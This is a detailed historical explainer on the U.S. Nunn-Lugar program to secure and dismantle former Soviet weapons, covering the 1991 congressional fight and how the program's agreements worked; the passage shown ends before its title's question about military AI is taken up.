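# The Nunn-Lugar program: paying to secure a former rival's weapons, and whether it could be done for military AI

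## What was the Nunn-Lugar program, and what was it meant to prevent?

Through the Nunn-Lugar program, the United States paid to secure and destroy the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the former Soviet Union. Congress created the program in December 1991. Its official name is Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), and its popular name comes from its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. The money came from the American defense budget, and the aid went to the successor states, the independent countries that replaced the Soviet Union. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus mattered most because they had long-range nuclear forces on their territory.

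In August 1991 a group drawn from the KGB, the army and the Communist Party detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and tried to take power in Moscow. The coup collapsed within days, but it wrecked the central government's authority, and one republic after another declared independence. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus announced that they had abolished the union, and by the end of the month it no longer existed. Congress's Nunn-Lugar law dates from December 12, when the Soviet Union still existed on paper, so its drafters provided for cooperation with the Soviet Union, "its republics, and any successor entities."

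### What the Soviet Union left behind

A nuclear warhead is the bomb, and its delivery system is the missile, bomber or submarine that carries it. One delivery system often carries many warheads. Each SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan held ten, so the 104 missiles there carried 1,040. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a warhead explode. States also keep it in bulk, outside weapons, at factories, laboratories and fuel stores.

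Missiles, warheads and fissile material differ in how easily they can be stolen. An intercontinental missile is too large to carry off, and without its warhead it is only a rocket. A small warhead fits in a truck. Fissile material is even easier to carry away, and its loss is harder to notice because much of it is metal, powder or fuel that a site has to weigh and measure rather than count. A thief would still have to build the bomb, but a bomb takes only kilograms of the material.

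According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2003), testimony from the audit office of Congress, Russia inherited about 30,000 nuclear weapons and 600 metric tons of weapons-usable nuclear material, along with 2,100 missiles and bombers to deliver the weapons. Russia also reported having 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, and it had about 40 institutes that had developed or produced biological weapons. The Soviet collapse left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, and thousands of junior ones, without full-time employment.

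The total number of Soviet nuclear weapons is a rough estimate. In *With Courage and Persistence*, the official history from the Pentagon agency that ran the program, Harahan (2014) gives about 27,000, of which 12,000 were strategic and 15,000 tactical. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons for striking an enemy's homeland. Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, and include nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range missiles. Outsiders were especially unsure how many tactical weapons there were. Harahan gives 15,000 for the whole Soviet Union in one place and 15,000 to 20,000 for Russia alone a little later.

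The strategic forces were easier to count. Harahan reproduces these figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, for January 1992 (the warhead column adds up separate figures for each type of force):

| State | Land-based missiles | Bombers | Submarine-launched missiles | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,064 | 101 | 940 | 7,449 |
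| Ukraine | 176 | 44 | 0 | 1,868 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | 40 | 0 | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

On these numbers, 3,309 strategic warheads were outside Russia. A site-by-site CIA list from September 1991 had 3,429, less than four percent more. The list stayed secret until Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) published it with other declassified papers in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*.

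### The dangers people feared

Despite its title, the U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991) created the program. In it, Congress found that the upheaval in the Soviet Union posed three types of danger. The republics might divide the weapons among themselves in a way that made accidents or conflict more likely. Someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its components. Weapons, parts or know-how might also leave Soviet territory and help other countries to arm.

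The Soviet Union's collapse left its nuclear arsenal divided among Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Nunn and Lugar, in their foreword to Harahan's history, rank the last three as the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world at that moment. The ranking counts the weapons on each country's territory, whether or not that country controlled them. Under an agreement that the four presidents signed at Almaty in late December 1991, Russia's president held the launch button but was to act with the agreement of the other three. The Ukrainian parliament had already said that it meant to get rid of the weapons, but it also insisted on a right of control over their "non-use." For a time, it was unclear who owned the weapons and who could restrict what others did with them. Yugoslavia was then breaking up in war, and Secretary of State James Baker called the worst outcome "Yugoslavia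 with nukes," a phrase that the Belfer Center's *Soviet Arsenal and Mistaken Calculus Caution* (1992) took up.

Theft and sale worried people for a different reason, which was that the warheads were being moved. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev had each promised to withdraw and scrap thousands of tactical weapons, up to 10,000 on the Soviet side. This disarmament was welcome, but it meant taking warheads away from the units that guarded them and sending them across a disintegrating country to depots. Blair (1992) thought the danger that "renegades" would capture or buy a weapon and offer it on the black market was especially acute for this reason. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 would also leave more warheads in storage, because it required both sides to cut their missiles and bombers but not to dismantle any warheads. In the U.S. Senate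 debate on the Nunn-Lugar amendment, Robert Byrd of West Virginia spoke of sales to terrorist organizations and the blackmail that could follow.

On December 15, three days after the program became law, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, they could still lose control of as many as 250. Blanton and Savranskaya call this a prediction and add that no warheads leaked. It looks more like an illustration, since Cheney assumed the 99 percent. His estimate of the total had a range of 5,000 weapons, twenty times the loss he was worried about, so an outsider with numbers like that could not have discovered the loss by counting.

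Unauthorized use is the fear least supported by the record of 1991. It would have required a breakdown of command, and *The Winter of the Soviet Military*, a CIA estimate of December 5, 1991, found that the centralized system of command and control was still operating. The estimate also found that the collapse was breaking up the Soviet military and that the high command could not stop this, so the danger was a forecast about where things were heading.

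The end of the Soviet dictatorship made its weapons less safe partly because of how it had guarded them. According to a November 1994 cable from the American embassy in Moscow, which Blanton and Savranskaya summarize, Soviet nuclear security had rested on secret-police restrictions over the whole of society and on the isolation of the materials and the specialists. The sites themselves lacked the protection that American sites had. Such a system can work well while the police state lasts, but once people could travel, trade and talk to foreigners, weak fences that had hardly mattered before became a security problem. Christoff similarly writes that security at Russia's weapons sites suffered as economic reform and a more open society coincided with a decline in central control.

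The other part was money. In July 1993 Russia's minister of atomic energy told President Boris Yeltsin that the staff of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two centers that designed Russia's nuclear weapons, had not received that month's salaries. Going unpaid gave people who knew how to build a bomb a reason to consider offers for their expertise.

Some people at the time thought Moscow was exaggerating the danger. Gorbachev had warned that without Western aid his reforms might fail and bring chaos to the nuclear arsenal, and the economist Grigori Yavlinsky and Gorbachev's adviser Yevgeni Primakov had published a similar warning. The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* dismissed these warnings as a disingenuous attempt to get Western money, though it granted that instability in the Soviet Union carried real dangers. The suspicion was reasonable, since a government that asks for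 money by pointing to its own unreliability has a strong motive to exaggerate. But there was other evidence for the danger. The CIA, which wanted nothing from Western donors, saw the military disintegrating. The minister's 1993 letter went to Yeltsin, not to Washington. He also needed money, but Yeltsin's office could check whether salaries had been paid.

### Why a rival's weakness was a threat

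For four decades, American planners had prepared for a deliberate Soviet attack, which they tried to deter by threatening to strike back. Deterrence works on a government that controls its weapons and has a country to lose, but it does little about an unpaid guard with a key or an unidentified buyer abroad. Protecting Soviet warheads from theft depended on the discipline of Soviet soldiers and the reach of Soviet command. As these weakened, the United States became less safe, even though its rival had become weaker and, for the moment, friendlier.

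The old threat of a nuclear attack remained, often from the same missiles that might now escape control. Harahan begins his history with the 43rd Rocket Army, the largest in the Soviet Union, whose 35,000 men manned missiles in Ukraine and Belarus with more than 1,300 warheads. In January 1991 it had to be ready at all times to launch at the United States and China. Within a year its missiles were in two new countries, its headquarters staff answered to commanders in a third, and thousands of its officers and men were asking for transfers to their native republics. An American official could fear that this army might obey an order to fire, or that in a few years it might stop obeying orders altogether. Destroying its missiles would help with the first worry, but the second also called for guards, locks, safe transport and somewhere to put the warheads.

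### Purposes, agencies and dates

The Nunn-Lugar law allowed the President to use up to $400 million of the 1992 defense budget for cooperation with three purposes: to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons; to transport, store, disable and safeguard weapons in connection with their destruction; and to establish verifiable safeguards against the spread of such weapons. As worded, the second purpose covered only weapons due to be destroyed, but Russia meant to keep a large arsenal. The Department of Defense did not begin helping to secure Russia's warhead storage sites until 1997.

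Congress made the Department of Defense the program's executive agent, which meant it held the money and ran the projects, later through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency. At first, other departments only lent their experts. From fiscal year 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, they took over the budgets and management of the projects that depended on their expertise. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked on securing fissile material. The State Department led the negotiation of the agreements required before any aid could be given. With European and Japanese support, it also helped set up a science center in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The Department of Homeland Security later added programs against nuclear smuggling.

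Strictly, "Nunn-Lugar" means the Defense Department's program, but many writers also use the name for the related Energy and State Department programs that developed alongside it. By early 2003 Congress had authorized more than $6.4 billion for the three departments' programs combined.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* is the source for the dates for the three states that gave up their weapons. Dates from 2005 on, except that of the repeal, come from the Congressional Research Service.

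- December 12, 1991: the Nunn-Lugar law takes effect.
- 1992: the United States and Russia conclude their umbrella agreement, the government-to-government agreement that sets the legal terms for all the aid.
- April 1995 to November 1996: Kazakhstan, then Ukraine (June 1996), then Belarus become states without nuclear weapons.
- February 2005: Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Bratislava, agree to speed up work on the security of Russian warheads.
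- June 17, 2013: the umbrella agreement with Russia expires, and the Russian Ministry of Defense leaves the program.
- Late 2014: Russia tells the United States that it will accept no more help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. That December Congress repeals the program sections of the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, as the Nunn-Lugar part of the 1991 law is called, while the program itself carries on in other countries.

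## Why did Congress agree to pay for a former enemy's disarmament?

Congress almost refused to pay. On November 13, 1991, the chairmen of the House and Senate Armed Services committees withdrew a plan to spend $1 billion of defense money on the Soviet Union, because members of both parties opposed it and the President would not defend it. Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a smaller version. Very little changed in the Soviet Union during those twelve days, so the reasons for the reversal must lie mostly in Washington.

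### The first attempt

Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, made the original proposal on August 28, 1991, a week after the Moscow coup collapsed. He wanted to take $1 billion out of a $291 billion defense bill and spend it on food and medicine for the Soviet Union that winter. He called the aid "defense by different means." He told reporters that the threat in the Cold War had been a deliberate attack, but the bigger threat now seemed to be chaos in a country with 30,000 nuclear weapons.

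Aspin had a legal reason to call the aid defense. A 1990 budget pact between Congress and the White House barred them from moving money between defense, domestic and international programs until the end of fiscal 1993, so Aspin could pay for Moscow's food from the Pentagon's budget only if it counted as defense. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney answered that shifting the money would break the pact. Senate Republican leader Bob Dole called it a "raid" on the defense budget and said that any such aid should come out of the $15 billion for foreign aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*.

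Sam Nunn, Aspin's counterpart in the Senate, joined him in September. Nunn had just met Gorbachev in Moscow, soon after the plotters released him, and was alarmed by what he saw there. *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Newman 2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with congressional staff, is the fullest account of what followed. Aspin kept his humanitarian aid in the joint draft, and Nunn added money for dismantling weapons and for defense conversion (moving arms factories and their workers into civilian production).

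Early in November, the two chairmen wrote the plan into the defense bill themselves while a conference committee of senators and representatives was reconciling the two houses' versions. They had not brought it to the floor of either house, and this route left no room for debate there, so colleagues had a point when they complained that nobody had consulted them.

The request also came at a bad time, during a recession. On October 30 the House had voted down the foreign aid bill, 262 to 159. A few days later Harris Wofford, a Democrat who had campaigned on domestic problems, won a special Senate election in Pennsylvania against Richard Thornburgh, Bush's former attorney general and the strong favorite. Democratic leaders were already accusing Bush of neglecting Americans for the sake of foreigners. Wofford's win suggested that the accusation worked, and Republicans did not want to give Democrats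 another example.

Members of both parties attacked the plan. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, said it played Santa Claus to the Soviet Union. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was outraged that the first billion dollars saved by the end of the Cold War would go to Moscow. Robert Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, thought the Soviets could find the money by no longer building missiles and submarines.

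Nunn and Aspin asked Bush for a statement of support. The administration replied only that it had "no objection" to the President having discretion to spend the money. Cheney called the bill foolish, although Aspin said Cheney had worked on the draft. Newman thinks Bush's advisers feared the foreign aid label with an election a year away, which is consistent with other events that autumn. Newman also suggests that the Soviet government gave a calm account, which the administration believed, while the Soviet military gave a more alarming one, which reached senators. That would help explain why Congress acted first, but it is based on a single interview with an unnamed source.

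The chairmen dropped the aid plan from the defense bill on November 13 because opponents might have blocked the whole defense budget with a filibuster. Nunn was furious. In a speech quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, he said colleagues had told him that they agreed with him but that their constituents wanted help for Americans for a change. He promised to try again early in 1992, though he expected election-year politics to get in the way.

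### Twelve days in November

He acted before the new year. Within days of the withdrawal, several well-known Soviet visitors were briefing senators, including Alexander Yakovlev, formerly one of Gorbachev's closest advisers. The most effective seems to have been Viktor Mikhailov, a senior official of the Soviet atomic ministry. He told a group of senators who followed arms control that his country would have to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000," and that it had neither the money nor the facilities to store and dismantle them. The senators worried about his uncertainty over the number as well as the cost. Ted Stevens of Alaska, a Republican who helped to host the delegation, was persuaded and offered to help find the money.

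Jack Matlock, until recently the ambassador in Moscow, was among those warning senators that conditions were getting worse. But in September he had testified that no republic except Russia had shown any desire for nuclear weapons, and he did not expect the republics to compete for the arsenal.

On November 19, David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, brought three experts to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar in Nunn's office. They were Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which he had just finished with three colleagues. It was the first thorough study of how political and economic collapse might affect control of Soviet nuclear weapons. Afterwards Carter and three Senate aides went to Lugar's office and drafted a bill.

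Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to breakfast, and Carter gave the briefing again. On November 22 the two senators made their case in the *Washington Post*. Another 24 senators had added their names to the amendment by the time it reached the Senate floor on November 25.

The Harvard study clearly influenced the text of the law. The three dangers that Congress listed match, almost word for word, the conclusion that Nunn read to the Senate from the study. Its effect on votes is harder to establish. Newman concludes that it probably strengthened those who were already in favor and moved some of the undecided. According to NTI (2012), a nonprofit that Nunn later helped to found, senators who disliked the politics "were won over on the substance." This account comes from the winning side, but it is plausible because Senate aides told Newman that only one or two dozen members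 care about any given arms control treaty. A breakfast for 16 could therefore reach a good share of the people whose judgment other senators would follow.

The new plan also had a Republican sponsor in Lugar, who was respected on foreign policy, whereas the earlier one had been a project of two Democratic chairmen. The sponsors had cut humanitarian aid and the retraining of soldiers and arms workers. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, cited those cuts when he explained why he was a cosponsor. Food aid returned the same day in a separate amendment, which would let the President spend $200 million on a military airlift.

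This time the sponsors attached the funding for Soviet disarmament to a bill that hardly anyone opposed, and Congress passed it. The United States had signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe, and the bill would let the country give surplus equipment to allies such as Greece and Turkey. Without it, the army would have had to destroy about 2,000 of its own tanks.

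### The argument on the floor

In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), speaker after speaker insisted that the money was not foreign aid. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told his constituents that he had voted against foreign aid for years and probably would again. Joseph Biden of Delaware said the sum, then $500 million, was a sixth of 1 percent of the defense budget. If it got Soviet weapons dismantled, he said, it would be the most cost-effective national security spending in American history. Nunn argued that the country could pay a little now or a great deal later, and reminded the Senate of a television advertisement in which a mechanic holds up a new oil filter and a huge bill for an engine overhaul.

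Only one senator questioned the sponsors at any length. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, said he shared their goal but worried that American money would free Soviet money for new weapons. He then asked who would judge the conditions they had attached, including whether a recipient's own investment was "substantial" and which military programs exceeded "legitimate defense requirements." The sponsors answered each time that the President would.

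Wallop's best question was whether Soviet arms control violations would stop the aid. In February 1991 the President had reported that the Soviet Union was violating both the treaty on missile defenses and the ban on biological weapons. Nunn replied that the President had to certify only that a recipient was "committed to" complying with its agreements, not that it was complying. Wallop said that such words bound nobody and that Presidents would interpret them to suit the politics of the day.

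Biden objected to the conditions for the opposite reason, and would have attached none. He said that if a man is pointing a gun at your head and does not know how to unload it, you would show him how, even if he had broken his promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage.

"Committed to" was the compromise between the two positions. It let supporters say that the money was not a blank check, and it left the President free to spend the money on a country with a poor record. In the law as U.S. Congress passed it, the President had to certify that a recipient was committed to:

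- making a substantial investment of its own resources in dismantling or destroying the weapons;
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction that it destroyed;
- not using fissile material or other parts from destroyed warheads in new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
- complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
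- observing internationally recognized human rights, including the protection of minorities.

Wallop's questions led Nunn to tighten the second condition on the spot. The fourth condition came from Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who cosponsored the amendment but missed the vote. Helms was the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee in 1991, not its chairman as some later accounts say, because Democrats controlled the Senate.

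All eight senators who voted no were Republicans, including Wallop and Smith. Leahy, D'Amato and Wofford voted yes. Dole, who in August had called Aspin's plan a raid, was a cosponsor. Hours later the Senate approved the food airlift by 87 to 7. Negotiators from the two houses then cut the amounts to $400 million for weapons and $100 million for the airlift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*. Congress finished work on the bill on November 27.

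The law provided no new money. The President could draw the $400 million only from the Pentagon's existing working capital or its operation and maintenance account. He could not take money from training, depot maintenance or anything else that the Secretary of Defense judged essential to the readiness of the armed forces. He also could not commit any of it until his budget director had determined that it counted as defense spending under the 1990 pact. This requirement settled in law the question that Aspin and Cheney had argued over in August. Congress would get 15 days' notice of each commitment and a report every quarter. The final text also added a clause to Nunn's original version about recipients repaying the United States in oil, minerals or industrial goods, but it applied only as far as the President thought appropriate.

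### What turned the Senate

The appeal to self-interest cannot explain the reversal on its own, because the sponsors had used it from the start and their first plan still failed. Aspin made the argument in August, and Nunn repeated it the day he withdrew that plan, saying that the best way to find money for schools and health care was to reduce the Soviet threat. Supporters probably still needed the argument to win.

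The narrower purpose only partly explains why the money was approved. The Senate still approved $700 million in all, most of the original $1 billion. Critics had mocked spending like the airlift two weeks earlier, yet it got one more vote than the weapons money. Splitting the plan in two may have made it easier for some senators to support, but the food aid was evidently not why the original plan had failed.

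Procedure probably mattered more than either. The first plan was part of a bill that the Pentagon needed, so a few opponents could threaten to hold up the entire defense budget. The second was an amendment to a minor bill, under an agreement that limited what opponents could do to it. The Senate may also have changed its mind less than the headlines suggested. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the first plan before anyone voted on it, so nobody knows how many of the 86 senators who voted for the second had supported the idea all along. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, was so unhappy to see the first plan dropped that he decided to vote against the defense bill.

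The truce between the parties was certainly new. Dole told the Senate that Bush was "getting a little tender from being beaten up" for helping people overseas, and that if senators voted heavily for the amendment, it would be unfair to criticize the President for spending the money. Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* also attributes the turnaround to the truce. Two weeks earlier, a senator who backed the plan risked an attack from either party, but now the leaders of both had publicly promised to leave the subject alone. The vote was safer still because it allowed Bush to spend the money without requiring him to.

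The White House did little to bring this about. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration supported the new version, but Nunn told the Senate on the day of the vote that he had met with no opposition and no positive support. When Byrd asked whether the administration was in favor, Dole said they did not yet know. Nunn was counting on a large majority to win Bush's support. Graham Allison of Harvard, in a recollection that Russia Matters reproduces, credits leaders in Congress with putting the problem on the agenda and legislating the program. He misremembers which bill they amended, but the debate supports his main point.

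It probably took both the briefings and the truce to get Congress to agree. The briefings gave a couple of dozen senators a strong reason to act, and the truce made it safe for the others to go along with them.

Congress would not have considered paying if Moscow had not asked for help. The first finding in the law is that Gorbachev had requested it, and Nunn, Lugar and Biden all cited Soviet requests in their speeches. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, has argued that the program was possible only while Moscow was a supplicant and Washington was generous to a beaten rival. The evidence from November 1991 shows little American generosity, and supporters won by denying that they were being generous. But Moscow's weakness was essential. It sent an official to tell American senators how many warheads it could not afford to dismantle, which a government confident of its own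 resources would have been very unlikely to do.

### Slow money

Many in Congress expected American officials to fly to the four nuclear successor states and quickly help secure and dismantle the weapons, but the work took far longer, for reasons described in the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Several departments and several offices within the Pentagon had to agree on what to do. The United States also had to conclude an umbrella agreement with each country first, and mistrust and Russian secrecy made the negotiations harder in 1992 and 1993.

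Some officials in the Bush administration were also reluctant. Newman cites Aspin's explanation that the administration had no role in writing the law and little enthusiasm for it. The program had been easy to vote for because Congress provided no new money. But this meant that every dollar for Russia had to come out of an account that some part of the Pentagon already expected to use, which made the program hard to run and gave officials little reason to hurry.

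Nunn and Lugar traveled to the former Soviet Union in 1992 and kept pressing for action. Their account, *Nunn-Lugar Initiative*, describes a report that urged the government to speed up aid for dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons.

The program moved faster after Bill Clinton became President in January 1993. Clinton put three men who had promoted the idea in 1991 in charge of carrying it out. Aspin became Secretary of Defense, Perry became his deputy and later his successor, and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the program. For fiscal 1994 Congress gave the program its own line in the defense budget, so the Pentagon no longer had to take the money from other accounts. Spending rose sharply by the middle of the decade.

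Congress provided between $300 million and $400 million of defense money each year from fiscal 1992 to fiscal 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Other aid for the region was less steady, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Assistance to the Former Soviet Union 1991-2001* shows. In 1994 members worried about the American deficit, the results of Russia's parliamentary election the previous December, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI had just arrested for spying for Moscow. In 1995 a new Republican majority took back money already approved for the region and cut the foreign aid bill, targeting Russia in particular. Aspin's insistence in 1991 that the Nunn-Lugar aid was defense protected it, because the money was in the defense budget, where those cuts did not reach it.

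The program still had opponents. By the middle of the decade, the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that an emergency measure had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy, that the urgent need had waned, and that the central purpose, destroying nuclear weapons, remained unfulfilled. Supporters tended to respond by pointing to the low cost. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the cost of all the departments' programs at about 0.3 percent of American military spending. That made the risk of funding them easier to defend, though it did not answer the charge that the money had achieved little.

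### Bans, certificates and waivers

Critics in Congress had more success against particular kinds of project. Housing was an obvious target, although officers needed somewhere to live when their missile bases closed. In the 1991 debate, David Boren of Oklahoma had described Soviet troops coming home from Eastern Europe to live in tents. Converting defense industries to civilian work was also open to attack, although Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut had warned in the same debate that unemployed weapons engineers might offer their skills to Iraq or North Korea, and that disgruntled officers might turn to authoritarian parties.

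The sponsors had left retraining out of the amendment in 1991, but within a few years the program was paying for housing and defense conversion. Critics saw this as foreign aid at the expense of the American armed forces. In the defense bill for fiscal 1997, Congress barred the program from spending on housing, job retraining, environmental cleanup and joint peacekeeping exercises with Russia. It later added conversion to the list. These projects were vulnerable because the program's supporters had promised that every dollar would buy American security. That was easier to show for a dismantled missile than for a retired colonel's apartment, even if the colonel would not leave his base without one.

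The President had to certify each year that a recipient was committed to all six of the 1991 conditions. For a decade Presidents did so for Russia without much difficulty, as Wallop had predicted. But in 2002 the George W. Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was committed to complying with its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and new projects in Russia stopped.

Bush had not meant to end the program, and he asked Congress for the power to waive the conditions. Members who opposed this thought a waiver would give up whatever leverage the United States had over Russian secrecy. Supporters replied that the weapons awaiting destruction endangered Americans whether or not Russia was honest about its laboratories. Congress at first allowed waivers for limited periods, then repealed the conditions in 2007, as Biden had wanted in 1991.

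## How did a project run, from signed agreement to destroyed missile?

Before the Pentagon could spend Nunn-Lugar money in a country, it needed an umbrella agreement with the government there, and then an implementing agreement for each kind of work. Officials from both sides then agreed on a list of what the work required, and the Pentagon signed a contract with a company. After the company delivered equipment or did the job, someone checked the result and the Pentagon paid. In the early years the Pentagon mostly bought goods and handed them over, so a contract could be completed before anyone had destroyed a weapon.

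### The umbrella agreement

Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the U.S.-Russian agreement in Washington on June 17, 1992. The text, *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992; SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement"), has fourteen short articles. Most of them state what Russia would or would not do. The United States promised to cooperate, but only as far as Congress provided the money.

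*Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*, by the former American official Susan Koch, gives several reasons why Russia accepted such lopsided terms. Russia lacked money, and both presidents wanted agreements to sign at their first summit. The Americans could also draw on existing defense assistance agreements with other countries, while the new Russian state had few laws or precedents on such matters.

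Russia agreed not to sue the United States, its staff or its contractors over damage to Russian state property, or over the death or injury of Russian personnel. It also took responsibility for third-party claims arising from the Americans' official work. The protection did not cover contract disputes, and people could still sue Russian citizens. American companies had good reason to want the clause, because the work involved explosives and rocket fuel, and one bad accident could have cost a firm far more than it earned. Russia needed the clause only to get those companies to do the work. In June 2002 an explosion at a missile plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, where the program was paying for a rocket fuel project, injured four workers and broke windows up to five kilometers away. The clause made no exception for deliberate harm, though Russia did obtain one in a separate 1998 agreement on plutonium.

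Russia agreed not to tax the aid, charge customs duties on it, require import licenses or inspect the shipments. Congress had voted the money for destroying weapons, and any tax would have diverted some of it to the Russian treasury. The exemption also helped the Russian ministries that received aid, since a fixed sum would buy them more, but tax and customs officials gained nothing from it. Ukraine's umbrella agreement had a similar exemption, yet American machinery sat in Ukrainian ports for weeks, and in a few cases for more than a year. In October 1996 the Ukrainian cabinet issued a decree that spelled out the contractors' exemption from taxes and fees, which gave port officials the instructions they had lacked.

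American government employees received the same legal status as an embassy's administrative and technical staff, which mainly protects them from arrest and criminal prosecution. This mattered because they would be visiting missile plants and closed military bases, where asking questions could look like spying. Russia already knew this status and its limits, so it was presumably easier to accept than one invented for the program.

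Russia could use the equipment only for the purpose the United States had supplied it for, and had to guard it against theft. It also needed written American consent before transferring ownership or possession to anyone outside the two governments and their agents. The Americans wanted these limits because a crane that lifts a missile out of a silo can also lower one in. In return, Russian ministries got free equipment they could not afford to buy. These restrictions, along with the terms on liability, taxes and immunity, would still bind Russia after the agreement ended.

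Finally, American officials could examine how Russia was using the aid, "if possible at sites of their location or use," and could inspect the records for three years after the agreement ended. They needed these checks to show Congress where the money had gone. Viktor Mikhailov, by then Russia's minister of atomic energy, had insisted that no American would enter a warhead storage site, and the words "if possible" left him room to refuse. The two sides put off agreeing on procedures.

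The agreement was to last seven years, though either side could end it on 90 days' notice. Koch explains that the negotiators chose seven because they expected the longest project, a storage facility for fissile material at Mayak in the Urals, to take about that long to build.

In 1999 the Americans expected to extend the agreement with a simple exchange of notes, but Russia asked for major changes to the terms on taxes, liability, immunities and audits. Koch thinks Russian officials now saw the existing terms as relics of a time when their government was too inexperienced, and too eager for good relations, to bargain well. Some of the terms also conflicted with laws Russia had passed since. The Americans refused to weaken them, partly because they expected Congress to restrict the program further if they did. In mid-May the Pentagon notified its contractors that all work in Russia would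 stop on June 17 unless the two governments signed an extension by then.

The Russian side found a solution, probably through its foreign ministry. Russia would apply the extension provisionally until its parliament ratified it, so that work could continue under the old terms without breaking Russian law. The United States accepted a few narrower readings of the text, for example that contractors had no immunity and that Russian export controls still applied.

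Koch credits the Russian ministries that had projects to lose, and the breadth of the agreement helped them. A dispute over liability might have ended a single project, but this one threatened submarine dismantling, chemical weapons destruction and warhead security at once, so several ministries had a reason to settle it.

### From a list of needs to a delivery

An implementing agreement set a spending limit and listed the aid. *Letter Dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States* (Ledogar, 1992), sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, contains the full text of one agreement on destroying chemical weapons. The Pentagon and a Russian presidential committee had signed it on July 30. The Pentagon would spend no more than $25 million, including transport. It had to provide five kinds of help, including a plan for the destruction work, detectors and alarms, and visits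 by Russian experts to American plants. It could also choose to provide six other kinds, such as mobile destruction equipment.

The Russian committee had six hours to collect an American shipment after hearing that it had reached Moscow, and ten days to accept the goods by confirming that they met the specifications. Faulty goods had to go back through the American embassy within 30 days. The Pentagon could examine how Russia used the aid up to three times a year, on 30 days' notice, and could separately visit places where its own contractors were working. But it accepted no responsibility for whether the goods worked or whether Russia used them properly.

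If an implementing agreement conflicted with the umbrella agreement, the umbrella agreement prevailed. The Americans therefore did not have to renegotiate liability and taxes for every shipment of equipment, and a Russian ministry could not weaken those terms in exchange for cooperating on a particular project.

Agreeing on the equipment took time. In February 1992 Secretary of State James Baker proposed seven kinds of help, and three of them became implementing agreements on the same day as the umbrella agreement: armored blankets to protect warheads in transit, equipment for responding to nuclear accidents, and containers for fissile material. According to Harahan, the two sides then argued over whose container design to use. American and Russian specialists compared the designs and recommended the Russian one with some American changes. Mikhailov also wanted a Russian factory to make the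 containers, but the Americans refused, citing the "Buy American" provisions in the law. A New Mexico company won the $40 million contract in September 1993, fifteen months after the agreement.

William Moon, one of the Pentagon's first project managers, recalled that even the agenda for a meeting had to go through several departments in Washington before the team could fly to Moscow. Once there, the delegates spent two days of each week agreeing on the written record of their discussions.

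Moon also handled one of the first deliveries. In July 1992 he flew to Moscow alone, found someone at the embassy willing to translate, and handed over a load of armored blankets on the airport tarmac. That load and one earlier shipment were all the Nunn-Lugar aid that reached Russia that year. By October the Pentagon had told Congress it proposed to commit $211 million to the program.

Deliveries could still be useful, as with a project to make Russian railcars safer for moving warheads. In August 1992 the United States promised up to $20 million for kits to upgrade 100 cargo railcars and 15 guard cars. Russia shipped a railcar to the United States within 90 days, and Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico used it to develop a kit with fire detectors, insulation and sensors. The United States then paid for workers at Russia's Tver railcar plant to install the kits between January 1994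 and April 1996. The Americans could see that the railcars had the kits, but only Russia controlled what the trains carried.

### Paying for results

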